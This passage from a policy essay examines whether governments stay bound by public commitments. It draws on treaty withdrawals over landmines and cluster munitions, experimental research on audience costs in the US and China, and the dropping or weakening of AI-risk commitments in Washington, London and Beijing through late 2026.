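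At least 22 treaty members, the International Committee of the Red Cross, the UN secretary-general and more than 100 Nobel laureates also objected to the five countries' departure. Britain had expressed regret in August 2024 over Lithuania's decision to leave the cluster munition ban. None of this changed the five countries' decisions, and their defence ties within NATO continued. Šakalienė's remark suggests one reason. She was addressing Russia as well as Lithuania's allies, and publicly giving up a restraint was part of the message. Some disapproval from humanitarian organisations may even help a government that is trying to look determined to fight.

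The withdrawals from the Ottawa Treaty have practical as well as symbolic consequences. The Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* reports that Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to produce mines again. Poland intends to lay them along its eastern border and may export some to Ukraine, according to Common Dreams. Worldwide, mines and other explosives left from wars killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, and at least 84% of them were civilians. The withdrawals cannot have caused that increase, because none of the five took effect before 27 December.

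### How long entrapment lasts under threat

| Government and weapon | Form of commitment | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, both weapons | Treaties | Still bound by both |
| United States, antipersonnel mines | Presidential policy | Ban rescinded in December 2025 |
| Lithuania, cluster munitions | Treaty | Left in March 2025 |
| Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, antipersonnel mines | Treaty | All out since February 2026 |
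| Norway, antipersonnel mines | Treaty | Still bound |
| Ukraine, antipersonnel mines | Treaty | Says it has suspended the ban |

Both bans came about when Western governments felt unusually safe. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Anti-Personnel Landmines* explains that the end of the Cold War let humanitarian questions rise on the international agenda. Campaigners had less success with governments that felt less safe. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Poland, Romania and Ukraine all stayed out of the cluster munition treaty, which was adopted the same year Russia fought a war with Georgia. Finland is a partial exception, because it joined the Ottawa Treaty in 2012, after that war.

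The clearest evidence that the threat weakened these commitments is geographic. Six NATO members share a land border with Russia, including Kaliningrad, and all six belonged to the Ottawa Treaty at the start of 2025. Five have left, and no other country has. The sixth, Norway, hosted the negotiations on the treaty's text in 1997 and later led the campaign against cluster munitions. Its foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, argued in 2025 that weakening the ban would make it easier for others to use mines again. Norway had built so much of its reputation on these treaties that it had more to lose by leaving than the other five did.

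A threat can end entrapment in two ways. In the earlier example, a government would lose 4 by complying and an expected 8 by breaking its word. If a threat makes the forbidden weapon more valuable, the loss from complying might rise to 9, and the government would break its promise. A threat can also make the audience more forgiving. If allies sympathise with a frightened country, so that exposure would lower its standing by only 4 instead of 10, the expected loss from breaking its word falls from 8 to 3.2. That is less than the 4 it would still lose by complying, so it would again break its promise. Both changes probably helped the five governments to leave, since their allies feared Russia too.

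Formal commitments lasted longer than policies, though some did not last. The Stimson Center counted seven American landmine policies since 1996, whereas Britain has kept to its treaties even while helping a country at war. Ben Wallace, defence secretary when Russia invaded, complains in his foreword to the Policy Exchange paper that the Ottawa Treaty "prevented us and others from helping Ukraine". He wanted to act differently and could not, which is good evidence that the treaty still restricted British policy in wartime, although British territory was not in danger of invasion.

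The American and Chinese statements about AI resemble the American landmine policies more than they resemble the treaties, since either government could drop most of them without notice. They also concern a technology that each government fears the other will use against it. Their agreement on human control over nuclear weapons is easier to keep than a promise to slow AI development would be, because neither government currently sees an advantage in letting a machine decide whether to use them. A promise to slow down would be hardest to keep when one side believed the other was pulling ahead.

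## Whether publics and elites punish leaders who go back on their word

American presidents reversed their landmine policies several times with no known loss at the polls. This raises doubt about the third condition for entrapment, an audience whose opinion matters to the speaker. In the dispute over EU enlargement, that audience was mostly other governments. Leaders also have audiences at home, made up of voters and of the politicians and officials who can obstruct or remove them. Political scientists use the term audience costs for the support or standing a leader loses by going back on a public commitment.

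### Why democracies should be bound more tightly

The idea comes from Fearon's (1994) model of international crises in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*. Two leaders dispute something, such as a piece of territory, and each can attack, back down or escalate at any moment. Backing down becomes more damaging as the confrontation continues in public.

In a simplified version, suppose that war would leave a leader worse off by c than conceding at the start, and that each public step of escalation adds a to the penalty for backing down. After t steps, the leader would rather fight than retreat if

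a × t > c

If c is 12, the leader is locked in after more than four steps when each step adds 3, but can still retreat without regret after eleven steps when each adds 1. An opponent who sees that the leader is locked in should concede, unless the opponent is locked in too, in which case they fight.

Fearon expected the penalty to grow faster in democracies, where voters can remove a leader who has embarrassed the country. If so, democratic leaders would bluff less often, and their opponents would take their threats more seriously. If the same logic applied to AI, an American president's warning would constrain later policy more than a Chinese leader's would.

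The argument assumes that voters find out about the retreat. *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication* (Potter and Baum 2010) points out that this requires a free press, because without one the public has no reliable way to learn how a leader's foreign policy turned out. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* (Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco 2018), a statistical study of disputes between states, supports this by identifying a free press and the rules for appointing and removing leaders as important influences on audience costs.

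### Experiments on empty threats

Audience costs are hard to measure in real crises because a leader who expects a heavy penalty for bluffing will not bluff, so the largest penalties never appear in the historical record. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, avoided this problem by asking more than 1,000 American adults about an imaginary crisis in which one country invades its neighbour. Some read that the president stayed out, and others read that he threatened to push the invaders back and then did nothing. American troops fought in neither version, so any difference in approval came from the empty threat.

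Tomz found that disapproval was 16 percentage points higher when the president had made the threat, and 32 points higher when he had sent troops, lost some of them and then withdrawn. The penalty appeared throughout the population, especially among politically active citizens. Tomz's preliminary evidence suggested that people were worried about the country's reputation.

Later researchers questioned how to interpret Tomz's 16-point penalty for backing down. Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger showed in 2016 that some Americans, particularly doves, disapproved of the president for threatening force at all, whether or not he carried out the threat. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, objected that Tomz had not compared the penalty for backing down with the penalty for going to war. A president who would lose 16 points by retreating may still retreat if a war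 would lose him 20. They therefore measured approval after every possible outcome of a crisis, including war.

Audiences also punish leaders less when they justify backing down. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found in 2012 that Americans were much more forgiving when a president said that new information had changed his mind. Between Trump's election in 2016 and his inauguration, Evers, Fisher and Schaaf ran an experiment, published as *Is There a Trump Effect?* (2019), that varied whether the leader who backed down was Trump, Barack Obama or an unnamed president. Republicans and Democrats punished Trump equally, but both were more lenient if he said that backing down was "in America's interest". Even Democrats who doubted his credibility accepted this justification, which almost any leader could give for almost any decision.

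An experiment in Japan in December 2021 tested a harder case, a scenario in which the government had already lost a disputed island to China. According to *To War or Not to War*, the government could still reduce its audience costs by emphasising the danger of war, emphasising the likely casualties, accepting United Nations mediation, or taking China to an international court.

Stephen Chaudoin's *Promises or Policies?* (2014) tested whether people care if a leader breaks a promise or care only about the policy. Americans in the experiment judged a president's decision on restricting imports, and some were told that it would break an international agreement. The broken agreement mattered mostly to people without firm views on trade. Those with firm views judged the president largely by whether they liked the policy.

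Chaudoin's result gives reason to doubt that voters will enforce a promise. The people most troubled by a broken promise are those who care least about the subject, and they are also the least likely to notice one or to change their vote because of it.

### Do leaders pay in real crises?

In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, Snyder and Borghard (2011) reviewed crises since 1945, including Suez, the Sino-Indian War, the Cuban missile crisis and the Iran hostage crisis. They found hardly any in which domestic audience costs had played a significant part.

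One reason is that leaders avoid clear threats. Snyder and Borghard cite an earlier study of twentieth-century crises that found no threat that committed a leader to something he wasn't already determined to do. Warnings of unspecified "grave consequences" were far more common. A leader who makes a vague threat can later claim that the opponent's action was not the kind he meant, or that a minor measure, such as boycotting the Olympics, fulfilled the threat.

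Another reason is that the public cares more about results than consistency. They found no case in which a public that opposed the use of force punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. In the few cases where leaders were punished, the public had wanted a hard line from the start and had often demanded the threat, so it is hard to tell whether people were angry about the broken threat or the weak policy.

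Defenders of the theory can reply that leaders avoid clear threats because they fear audience costs, so the rarity of punished bluffs is weak evidence against it. Snyder and Borghard answer that empty threats are bad policy, so a prudent leader would avoid them even if nobody at home were watching. The record of a crisis rarely shows which motive was stronger, but both sides agree that most leaders leave themselves room to back down.

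Their objection is a weaker challenge to rhetorical entrapment than to Fearon's theory. A military crisis may last days or weeks, which gives critics little time to turn a vague statement into a firm one, whereas the Central European governments had several years to do this. The finding about results is more serious, because it suggests that voters will enforce a promise mainly when they already want what was promised.

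### Chinese respondents

Fearon's reasoning implies that Chinese leaders should face smaller audience costs than American presidents. Li and Chen (2018), in *Public Opinion, International Reputation, and Audience Cost in an Authoritarian Regime*, repeated Tomz's experiment with 3,261 Chinese adults in February and October 2014, replacing the American president with the Chinese government. The table compares their results with Tomz's.

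| What the government did before backing down | Rise in disapproval, United States | Rise in disapproval, China |
|---|---|---|
| Threatened to use force | 16 points | 12 points |
| Displayed force | 16 points | 7.5 points |
| Used force, no casualties | 23 points | 6.8 points |
| Used force, with casualties | 32 points | 13 points |

Chinese respondents punished an empty threat nearly as much as Americans did, but the penalty did not grow steadily with escalation. Li and Chen suspect that respondents gave their government some credit for showing its strength. The people who turned against the Chinese government had mostly been neutral, whereas the American president lost people who would otherwise have approved of him.

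The Chinese figures are less certain than they appear in the table. In the first wave, with 1,037 respondents, the rise after an empty threat was only 5.6 points and was not statistically significant. In the second wave, it was 14 points. An online research company recruited both samples from volunteers, and about 90% of respondents had a college education. College-educated respondents punished the government more than others did, so the penalty in the whole population is probably smaller.

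Li and Chen also worried that Chinese readers would find the scenario strange, because China officially opposes intervening in other countries. In May 2015 they gave another 2,114 people a more realistic one, in which the United Nations sends peacekeepers to a war zone and the mission fails. Disapproval was 7.3 points higher if China had promised troops and never sent them than if it had stayed out, and 10 points higher if it had sent them and withdrawn them early. Keeping the promise had no effect on disapproval, even though the mission failed in that version too. About 62% of those who disapproved of the broken promise mentioned China's international reputation or credibility when asked why.

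The peacekeeping result is the most useful for judging statements about AI, because it concerns a promise to cooperate rather than a threat to fight. It also suggests that Chinese citizens can object to a broken promise for its own sake. But the promise was definite, and respondents could easily see that the government had broken it.

A Chinese leader can gain support by sounding tough if he doesn't say exactly what he will do. *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (Weiss and Dafoe, 2019) reports two experiments on territorial and maritime disputes. Chinese citizens disapproved more of inaction after an explicit threat to use force, but they approved of vague threats that the government never carried out. Approval also rose when the government justified restraint by invoking future success.

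The public's reaction also depends on the reason a leader gives for backing down. Quek and Johnston (2018), in *Can China Back Down?*, tested five reasons in a 2015 experiment about an imaginary conflict with Japan. Approval of concessions rose when the leader switched to economic sanctions, appealed to China's peaceful identity, said conflict would harm the country's development, or accepted United Nations mediation. Approval fell, especially among nationalists and hawks, when he backed down in the face of American military threats. A China Pulse poll published in March 2026, *Geopolitics Guides Chinese Public Assessment of Neighbors*, found similar flexibility. More respondents supported than opposed negotiating over Chinese claims in the South China Sea if the Philippines reduced its military cooperation with the United States.

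Chinese leaders would therefore find an AI safety promise easier to keep if they could present it as their own policy. American pressure to honour it could make keeping it look like surrender.

### What counts as an audience in China

Disapproval in a survey harms a leader only if people can act on it. Li and Chen argue that audience costs in an autocracy require three things: people at home must have some way to punish the leader, they must dislike the retreat, and foreigners must be able to observe this. Their experiments show only that people dislike the retreat.

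They did ask respondents who disapproved in the first wave what they would do about it. About 52% said they would forward posts online, 23% said they would write their own, and 24% said they would do nothing. These are only intentions, and censors decide which posts stay up. Li and Chen cite research showing that in the early 2010s the censors tolerated much criticism of leaders but removed posts that might lead to collective action. The government watches online opinion for signs of unrest, so disapproval could still influence it without an election.

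The state can also choose when to involve the public. Weiss (2013) argues in *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China* that allowing anti-foreign protests is a believable sign that Chinese leaders will not compromise, because such protests are dangerous to suppress later. But Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific* notes that foreigners could also see state-led outrage as a bluff, a distraction from problems at home or a sign of a dispute within the leadership.

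This mechanism depends on a public that is angrier than the government. China has such a public on foreign policy. Weiss later found in five surveys that Chinese attitudes were more hawkish than dovish, and that internet users and elites were more hawkish still. No comparable public anger is visible about loss of control over AI, and crowds have not protested in Beijing for more safety testing.

The party elite do not need a free press to learn that a policy has failed. Senior officials heard Xi raise the risk of losing control of new technologies at the closed session in January 2026. In some one-party states, such people can coordinate to remove a leader who has blundered, but it is doubtful that they would do so over a broken promise. In Li and Chen's experiments, disapproval rose by 6.3 points among party members when the government backed down, compared with 11 points among everyone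 else. The comparison group contained only 161 party members, so the difference may be due to chance, and ordinary members are not the leadership. Li and Chen offer the plausible explanation that members have good reason not to object because the party controls promotion. Xi has also concentrated so much power that an organised challenge from senior officials is unlikely.

### From military threats to warnings about a technology

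Nearly all of this evidence concerns military threats. Researchers have applied audience-cost arguments to other subjects, but Bearce and Cook (2015) describe the experimental results on individual citizens as somewhat mixed. A warning about AI differs from a threat in several ways that affect how much of the evidence applies.

Unlike a threat, a warning such as the one in the Bletchley Declaration describes a danger without saying what the speaker will do. Some evidence suggests that a warning can still create expectations. *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes* (Dafoe, Liu and colleagues, 2022) found that in China, leaders who drew attention to a foreign provocation faced more disapproval if they then failed to act. A leader who calls AI dangerous may likewise increase demand for action. But loss of control over AI, unlike a provocation, has no foreign culprit and does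 not touch national pride.

A failure to follow through is also harder to see on AI safety than in Tomz's scenario, where the invader wins and everyone knows that the president did nothing. A government that neglects AI safety postpones a regulation or cuts a testing institute's budget, and most citizens never hear of it. A serious accident would bring old warnings back into the news, but much of the anger would be about the accident rather than the government's failure to act on what it had said.

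People punish leaders who abandon a military threat largely because looking weak to a foreign enemy hurts national pride, but a leader who drops a promise of caution to develop AI faster may look strong. In the experiment closest to the AI case, Jack Levy and colleagues asked Americans in 2015 about presidents who promised to stay out of a conflict and then entered it. Respondents punished this inconsistency too, but less than they punished backing down from a threat. Hawks are likely to be the harshest critics of a leader who abandons a threat, but the most forgiving of one who abandons restraint.

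Leaders can also easily find excuses for going back on their word about AI, because new information arrives constantly. They can always say that a rival has moved ahead or that safety methods have improved. The experiments suggest that such excuses would remove part of the penalty, even among political opponents.

A crisis usually begins and ends under one leader, whereas AI policy takes years and may outlast the leader who made it. When Trump rescinded Biden's AI order, he broke no promise of his own, so voters could object to the decision but could hardly accuse him of inconsistency.

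A modest general dislike of governments that break definite promises probably carries over to AI policy. Li and Chen found this dislike in China even when no enemy or threat was involved. It would apply to a promise to test AI models by a set date, but hardly at all to an expression of concern.

### Polling on AI and the 2026 midterms

Americans worry about AI and want the government to regulate it. In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 50% of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. Gallup asked that spring whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. About 80% said yes, and 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible. In an Ipsos survey reported in Stanford University's *AI Index* for 2025, 83% of Chinese respondents thought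 AI products and services did more good than harm, compared with 39% of Americans.

These polls measure support for a policy. A voter who wants AI regulated will dislike a president who refuses to regulate it, whatever that president said earlier. To measure audience costs, a researcher would have to adapt Tomz's design and describe three presidents who all decline to regulate AI: one who never mentioned loss of control, one who warned about it, and one who promised tests by a certain date. Any extra disapproval of the second and third would be the penalty for going back on their word. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

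The midterms of November 2026, in which the Democrats won both houses of Congress, offer another kind of evidence. AI was a newly prominent issue. According to the law firm WilmerHale, candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills that people blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. Voters can see these harms in their own lives, and none of them involves a government that abandoned a warning about loss of control.

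According to an analysis that month in Transformer, a publication on AI policy, AI had not decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The Democrats' victory is therefore weak evidence that the public punished anyone over AI, and even weaker evidence that it punished a broken promise.

The same analysis found that campaign groups promoting AI safety had done well, while those funded by the AI industry had done poorly. Candidates may conclude that an organised minority can help or hurt them even if most people vote on other issues. Unlike ordinary voters, such groups also have the time and motive to collect old statements. They have less influence over Trump, who can veto a bill and whom the constitution bars from running again, than over members of Congress who face another election in 2028.

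## AI risk statements that were dropped, and what dropping them cost

Since January 2025, governments have dropped or weakened several public commitments on AI risk. If such commitments constrain governments, dropping or weakening them should have brought penalties. A penalty here means lost votes, a defeat in court, a blocked bill, a partner's refusal to cooperate, or a forced return to the old position. Criticism alone does not count, because almost every decision attracts some. The penalty must also result from the broken commitment, not from dislike of the new policy.

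The consequences of a government's statements can take years to appear. The Soviet government's Helsinki promises did it little harm for about a decade. Before judging whether dropping a statement hurt a government, it is reasonable to wait at least until each audience has had one real chance to respond, which means a national election for voters, a full session for a legislature and the next summit for other governments. American voters have had a midterm election since the reversals of early 2025, but not a presidential one. British voters may have to wait until August 2029 for a general election. It is too early to say more than that these reversals have not yet hurt the governments that made them.

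### The end of Biden's order

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day in office, in a document that also cancelled dozens of other Biden measures. Three days later he signed a replacement that required officials to review everything done under the old order and to remove obstacles to American dominance in AI.

The change of government let Trump drop the reporting requirement with very little political damage. The Republican platform of July 2024 had promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, so Trump was keeping his word to his own voters. He also had little to dismantle, because Congress had never written the requirement into law and the Commerce Department had not finished the permanent reporting rule it proposed in September 2024 when Biden left office. AI companies had no reason to sue to keep the requirement.

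Democrats and former Biden officials objected, but without effect. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) lists international projects that the Biden administration had led and that lost priority under Trump. One was the G7's code of conduct for AI developers, which drew heavily on promises that companies had made to Biden's White House. The United States lost influence over these projects, but it is hard to say this hurt a president who did not want them.

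The closest thing to a political setback from dropping the statements came in 2025, when Republicans in Congress tried and failed to stop states from enforcing most of their own AI laws. As Kraus notes, they offered no federal rules in return. The Senate removed the proposed ban by 99 votes to 1 that July. Opponents could argue that the ban would leave people with no protection at all, which would have been a little less persuasive if Biden's order had still been in force. But the senators were defending state laws on matters such as child safety, and their case did not depend on Biden's statements about loss of control.

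The administration restored some oversight of advanced models in 2026, after one of them showed dangerous hacking abilities. There is little sign that Biden's words had forced it to. One part of Biden's policy survived without any such incident. When the White House budget office rewrote the rules for the government's own use of AI in April 2025, it still required agencies to test high-impact systems and keep people overseeing them, though the rules don't apply to AI companies.

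### The refusals in Paris

The Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025 was the third in the series that began at Bletchley Park. About 60 countries, including China, signed its closing statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice President Vance criticised "hand-wringing about safety" in his speech there.

It is debatable whether either country dropped a commitment by refusing to sign the Paris statement. Neither had promised to sign it, and neither withdrew from the Bletchley Declaration. Their general promise in that declaration to keep cooperating did not oblige them to accept any text a later host wrote. The Paris statement also contained little about safety. *The AI Governance Arms Race* (Csernatoni 2024) had warned four months earlier that the organisers were playing down safety in favour of economic growth.

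The British government similarly complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security, so it could claim to be upholding the Bletchley agenda. The American refusal is harder to reconcile with Bletchley, because Vance attacked the concern about AI risk itself and warned that restrictions would mean "paralyzing" a promising technology.

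Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, said Britain's refusal to sign in Paris could undercut its credibility on AI safety. No partner acted on that view. According to Kraus, in the following months the British AI institute signed a memorandum with its Canadian counterpart, and Britain held its first dialogue on AI with China. The next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, produced another non-binding declaration. According to Floridi's *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect*, 88 countries and international organisations adopted it. The United States was among them, so its refusal to sign in Paris had not excluded it.

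Other democracies said less about risk without refusing anything. In its 2023 code of conduct, the G7 asked developers to test their models for biological threats and self-replication. The G7 leaders' June 2025 statement on AI did not contain the word "safety". No member withdrew from the code, so critics had no decision to object to.

Kraus suggests that some leaders stayed off the subject to avoid conflict with Trump, who had threatened tariffs and other measures against foreign rules that hurt American technology companies. If so, the third condition for entrapment now worked against the commitment, because the audience that mattered most to America's allies had come to dislike talk of AI safety. Governments would have risked more by repeating their old warnings than by letting them lapse. Trump cannot be the whole explanation, because France had begun planning its growth-focused summit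 well before his election.

### Two renamed institutes

Days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute said it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", although in 2023 it had pledged to study bias and misinformation. In June 2025 the United States renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its new duties included guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

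Both governments escaped their earlier statements by reinterpreting them, replacing a broad word with a narrower one and keeping the work that fitted it. In Britain, the narrower word still covered loss of control. In October 2026, the Cabinet Office press release *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) named loss of control among the dangers the government was preparing for and announced that the institute was testing the latest models. By then the institute had more than a hundred technical experts and had found that two OpenAI tools could complete its hardest hacking test within five hours.

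The renaming therefore did the British government very little harm, and it may have helped. Many Republicans regard "AI safety" as a euphemism for left-wing social policy. Senator Ted Cruz, for example, accused an AI policy group in April 2025 of promoting "so-called 'safety' standards" that matched Biden-era censorship. An institute with "security" in its name probably found it easier to keep working with the US government. People who had relied on the pledge to study bias did lose something, and they had no way to penalize either government.

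### Britain's promised AI law

Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The commitment was fairly definite, because it specified who would be regulated and that the rules would be binding, but it had no date. The wording soon weakened. Jones (2026), in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*, compares the manifesto with the new government's first King's Speech that July, in which the monarch read out the government's planned bills. In the speech, ministers promised only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation".

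After that they mostly delayed. Chris Holmes, a Conservative member of the House of Lords who had proposed his own AI bill, quoted the 2024 promise in *The upcoming King's Speech*, a spring 2026 opinion piece in Computer Weekly. He recalled that the government was supposed to have a draft bill ready by the end of 2024. Neither that draft nor a consultation that ministers had signalled in autumn 2025 ever appeared.

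Ministers also reinterpreted the promise. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, Narayan (2025) said that "AI is already regulated in the UK" and cited laws on data protection, competition and equality. Those laws already existed when Labour promised new ones, so their existence could not explain why the new ones had become unnecessary. In another answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, the government declined to "speculate on legislation" before the next session. The next King's Speech, on 13 May 2026, contained no AI bill.

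Prime Minister Keir Starmer was then close to losing his job. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) expected any successor to face pressure to carry out the 2024 manifesto. Andy Burnham, who replaced him, gave Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, a seat in the cabinet. But Narayan soon gave a new reason not to legislate. Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that he told an audience at Labour's autumn conference Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the power and data centres to build it and copyright law made it illegal to train a leading language model there. He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

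John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, thought Narayan was overstating the law. A developer who trains a model on unlicensed material may have to pay damages to the copyright owners, but no British law forbids anyone to build a powerful AI system. Copyright also doesn't restrict models that companies train abroad and sell in Britain, which are the ones British people use.

The government then partly reversed course. On 12 October, in a speech published as *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised to "legislate wherever necessary". A week later ministers proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which had almost completed its passage through Parliament. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a modest measure to help the government learn how AI security incidents happen and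 prevent repeats, with consultation and detailed rules to follow.

Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the same clause much more broadly. If an energy company used an AI model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier, wherever it was based. Ministers could then inspect the developer, require tests and impose penalties for refusal. Smith objects to the clause, mainly because ministers introduced it too late for proper scrutiny. If her reading is right, the clause would deliver a good part of what the manifesto promised, through a bill on a different subject.

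This case comes closest to a forced return, but critics citing the manifesto were probably not the main cause. Breese links the growing pressure on ministers to recent newspaper reports that AI agents were attacking government bodies in Australia, Canada and the United States, and to the recent resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the American AI company Anthropic, who left with a warning about human extinction. A government that had never promised a law would have faced much the same demands.

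The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, most of whose members are Labour MPs, went further in November. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), its report, found that Britain had no legislative framework for the safety of the most advanced AI. It listed ten gaps, including no legal right to examine a model before release and no power to halt its use. It praised the AI Security Institute but pointed out that the Institute is not a regulator and depends on companies' goodwill.

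Burnham told MPs on 30 November that AI had reached a "tipping point", and ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports his warning that it could outpace human control. He proposed four principles, starting with human control at every level, but no law. Six days later his business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, ruled out a law. Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, quotes him as saying that solving the problem was "not as easy" as passing a law. According to Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*, he also opposed legally requiring independent tests before release, because Britain might lose access to the best models. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons committee, replied that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

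The available figures give Reynolds some support. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British think tank, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. The two rates differ by only four percentage points, even though the EU has a far-reaching AI law and Britain has none. But the few delayed models could be the most important ones, and a small market has less power than the EU to make developers accept its terms.

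By early December 2026, the government had neither kept nor formally withdrawn the promise. It had not lost a vote in Parliament over the missing bill, and the courts could not order it to introduce one. Computer Weekly reports that 89% of people polled by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, supported an independent AI regulator. Like the American polls, this poll measures support for a policy.

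### China's missing AI law

Abandoned Chinese commitments are harder to find, partly because so few were definite. The clearest candidate is a comprehensive AI law. In June 2023 the State Council, China's cabinet, listed a draft AI law in its legislative plan for the year, among the bills it was preparing for the national legislature. The 2024 plan listed it again, but the 2025 plan mentioned only legislative work for the "healthy development" of AI.

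At the end of 2025, China still had no comprehensive AI law, but it continued to regulate AI in smaller pieces. It introduced rules on labelling AI-generated content, and in October 2025 the legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. In the article, which took effect in January 2026, the state promises to support AI research and to improve risk monitoring and safety supervision.

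The State Council backed out of the bill by leaving it off a list, and it faced no visible consequences. It had never published the draft text, so nobody could say which protections had disappeared. Chinese legal scholars had written model laws and wanted the government to act, but they made their case by recommending provisions, and publicly accusing the government of bad faith would have been risky. Foreign governments had no stake in the bill.

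An entry in a legislative plan is a weaker commitment than a promise to voters, and Chinese bills often slip from one year to the next. It is also unclear how much the Chinese law would have dealt with loss of control. Still, the comparison with Britain fits poorly with the idea that democracies are more tightly bound by what they say. Both governments announced an AI law in general terms, postponed it and turned to amending a cybersecurity bill or law. In Britain, politicians and journalists publicly quoted the government's earlier statements, which embarrassed it and perhaps made it act with some haste in October 2026 but did not lead to an AI law.

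### Which condition failed

| Case | Definite commitment | Someone to invoke it | Audience whose opinion matters | No cheap way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order | Yes | Yes, but with little influence | No | No |
| Paris refusals | No | Yes, mainly charities | Partly for Britain, hardly for the United States | No |
| Renamed institutes | Partly | Few | Partly for Britain, hardly for the United States | No |
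| Britain's AI law | Yes, but without a date | Yes | Yes | No |
| China's AI law | Partly | No | Unclear | No |

The fourth condition failed in all five cases. This is less informative than it looks, because in each case the government dropped or set aside its statement, and a government that does so has nearly always found an acceptable way out. A fairer comparison would include commitments that governments wanted to drop but kept.

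These statements were easy to drop partly because, unlike the Soviet promises at Helsinki, none was part of a bargain. Nobody had given Biden, Starmer or the State Council anything in return, so nobody had anything to take back. The British and Chinese bills also had no binding deadline, so each further delay looked small.

The audience condition failed next most often, mainly in Washington. The Trump administration had little reason to care what admirers of Biden's policy thought. Britain is the hardest case for a sceptic to dismiss, because three of the four conditions were at least roughly in place. It is also the only one of the five cases in which the government has moved back towards a promise its own party had made.

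### Whether a new government is bound

A government's public statement can legally bind its successors, as a treaty does, but it rarely does so. In 1974 the International Court of Justice ruled that France had taken on a legal obligation by publicly declaring that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, because its statements showed an intention to be bound. The Bletchley Declaration shows no such intention, and a president's order to his own officials is not addressed to other states.

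The political damage from dropping a statement depends on whether the audience blames the state or the person who made it. The political scientists Fiona McGillivray and Alastair Smith argued in 2008 that governments often punish a particular foreign leader, and that a new leader can restore cooperation. By the same reasoning, a new leader such as Trump can disown a predecessor's promise with less political damage than the predecessor would have suffered.

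Burnham, by contrast, inherited a parliamentary majority that Labour had won on the 2024 manifesto, so he could not easily call the promise somebody else's. DLA Piper correctly predicted that he would face pressure but did not say how long he could resist it. He has resisted it for several months already. A manifesto seems to bind a successor from the same party enough that they need an excuse for not keeping its promises.

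Governments also reverse position without a change of leader. France proposed in 2022 that the EU's AI Act should cover general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. By late 2023, under the same president, Emmanuel Macron, it was opposing binding rules for them. Kraus connects the change to Mistral, a French AI company founded in the meantime, one of whose co-founders was a former minister under Macron. Other governments and the European Parliament insisted on rules for such models, and France had to accept a compromise that included them. France lost because it was in a minority, and the others would have wanted those rules whatever it had proposed in 2022.

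Organisations set up to deal with AI risk have lasted longer than government statements about it. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government created the British institute in 2023, and it has survived a change of governing party, a new name and two further prime ministers. It had staff and a budget, and companies had become used to working with it. By late 2026 ministers were using it as an argument against the promised law. Constantin reports that officials feared the institute could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator were created.

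### Refusing to sign as self-protection

A government that expects others to hold it to a statement can simply avoid making it. If governments do this, it is indirect evidence that they think their statements can constrain them, even without legal force.

Some official behaviour fits this idea. The White House AI Action Plan of July 2025 attacked "vague 'codes of conduct' that promote cultural agendas", although such codes are voluntary. The administration would have had little reason to mention them if it considered them harmless. It may have expected companies, courts or foreign regulators to treat a voluntary code as a standard, which is close to what research on norms predicts. British ministers also became more careful, moving from promising binding regulation to promising to seek legislation, and then to declining to speculate about it.

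The Paris refusals are weaker evidence than they appear. Vance wanted to show Europeans and American voters that policy had changed, and refusing to sign in front of the other delegations was a good way to do it. A government can refuse to sign a text it considers meaningless if refusing is useful. Britain may have wanted to stay close to Washington, although it denied this, or may have disliked the text. It had little to fear from a statement that signatories were free to ignore.

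The 2024 Council of Europe treaty on AI and human rights is a clearer example of caution, because American negotiators sought exemptions for private companies before the Biden administration signed it. But that treaty is legally binding, and governments usually bargain over legal duties. A better example would be a government that refused to sign a non-binding declaration until the others deleted a deadline or a reporting duty. Internal papers from the Paris negotiations might contain such a case.

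### Warnings without action

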